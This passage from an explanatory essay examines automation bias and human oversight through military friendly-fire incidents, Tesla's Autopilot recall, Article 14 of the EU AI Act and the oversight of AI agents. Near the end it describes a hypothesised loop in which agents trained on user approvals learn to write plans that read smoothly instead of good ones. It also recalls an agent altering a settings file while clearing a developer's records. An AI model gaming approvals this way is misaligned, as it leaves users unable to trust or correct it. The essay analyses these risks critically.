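In some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which requires a person's approval to fire. The operators approved attacks on aircraft the system had misidentified. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the displays, software and operating procedures, so the operators' trust was only part of the problem.

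The Navy leaves more to its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when AEGIS is working automatically. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment that sends identification requests to aircraft may be faulty.

This approach failed too. In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all of the nearly 300 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

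Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias against automation, but the evidence fits at least as well with the explanation that the crew expected an attack and misread the display to match. That would be a failure of sensemaking, and changing how much the crew trusted AEGIS might not have prevented it.

The comparison can't show which approach is safer because it doesn't include how often each service identified aircraft correctly under similar conditions. The events were also 15 years apart, and the Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. Under the manual, sailors should assume that an aircraft is hostile if time is short and it doesn't identify itself correctly, so they could still fire too soon even if they had learned to doubt their equipment.

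The Patriot incidents show that an approval step can fail when an organization trains its people to act fast and trust the system, and adding a second button to press would not have changed that training.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the system. He wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in calls and messages, though he almost certainly knew that drivers were supposed to pay attention.

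The driver in the fatal crash had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. NHTSA, the road-safety agency, later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars with Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature. A software update made alerts more prominent, added more checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came with no required training and that drivers could ignore some of the new safety features.

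NHTSA opened a new investigation in April 2024 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues wrote that the update's effect was still unclear. The crashes show that the update doesn't prevent every crash. To find out whether it helped, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile with Autosteer on, before and after the update, on similar roads.

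Monitoring hands or eyes also measures attention only indirectly. Someone can hold the wheel and face the road while thinking about work, much as Manzey's students opened the right readings without taking them in. The threat of suspension may work better than another alert because it gives drivers a reason to care about the alerts, but it can't make them notice a slow drift out of the lane.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

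The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. It requires providers to design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
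- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

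Article 14 calls for users to be aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak remedy. Explaining the bias to students in Skitka's study reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A provider could warn every user about overreliance and still supply a system whose errors users have no practical way to detect. Article 14's other duties matter more, especially if regulators ask for evidence that typical users can spot a failure in the time they have.

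Article 14 also requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions. In Skitka's experiment, a second person made no significant difference, but the pairs worked side by side on a shared task. Separate checks should do better if neither person sees the other's answer and both have evidence besides the system's output.

### Can human oversight be the main safeguard?

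Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight needs four things: knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the chance to step in before a failure does harm. They found that the makers of the agents they observed mostly provide the chance to step in, through approval requests and pause buttons, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Users then get the blame for failures they were in no position to prevent. Passi and Singh call these users "moral crumple zones", a borrowed term that refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

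*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop that would weaken oversight further. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce plans that read smoothly rather than good ones. The paper reports no experiment showing the whole loop.

The paper argues that people will find it harder to adapt to agents than they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions whose consequences they have to foresee. It also predicts that agents will change faster than people can adapt. Bahner's experiment gives some support to the view that people will adapt, since students monitored an aid much better after one session of seeing it fail. But they learned about only one aid, and its behaviour stayed the same.

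Others argue that more reliable AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that people with conflicting needs will never agree on what a perfect agent should do. For everyday errors, the argument that reliability can replace oversight is stronger than the paper acknowledges, because a better system can let fewer errors through even if its users stop paying attention. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because a long run of good results provides little evidence of how likely they are.

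A more modest defence of human oversight is that an imperfect check still has value. The crew who flew the Lion Air 737 MAX on the flight before its crash stopped MCAS without having been told that it existed. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 actions and its user catches half of these, so that one in 2,000 actions does harm. If limits on what the agent can access also block 90% of harmful actions, and the two safeguards fail independently, the figure falls to one in 20,000. The user's checks help, but in this example the limits reduce the risk much more.

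The assumption of independence is optimistic, since an action that looks ordinary may get past both. Someone also has to set the limits, which Passi and Singh call steering. They note that a user who has to spell out every detail beforehand loses much of the benefit of delegating. Some limits are easy to set, though. The developer who wanted her test records cleared could have given the agent a password that worked only for the test database. The changed settings file would then have caused an error message, whether or not she had read the agent's request.
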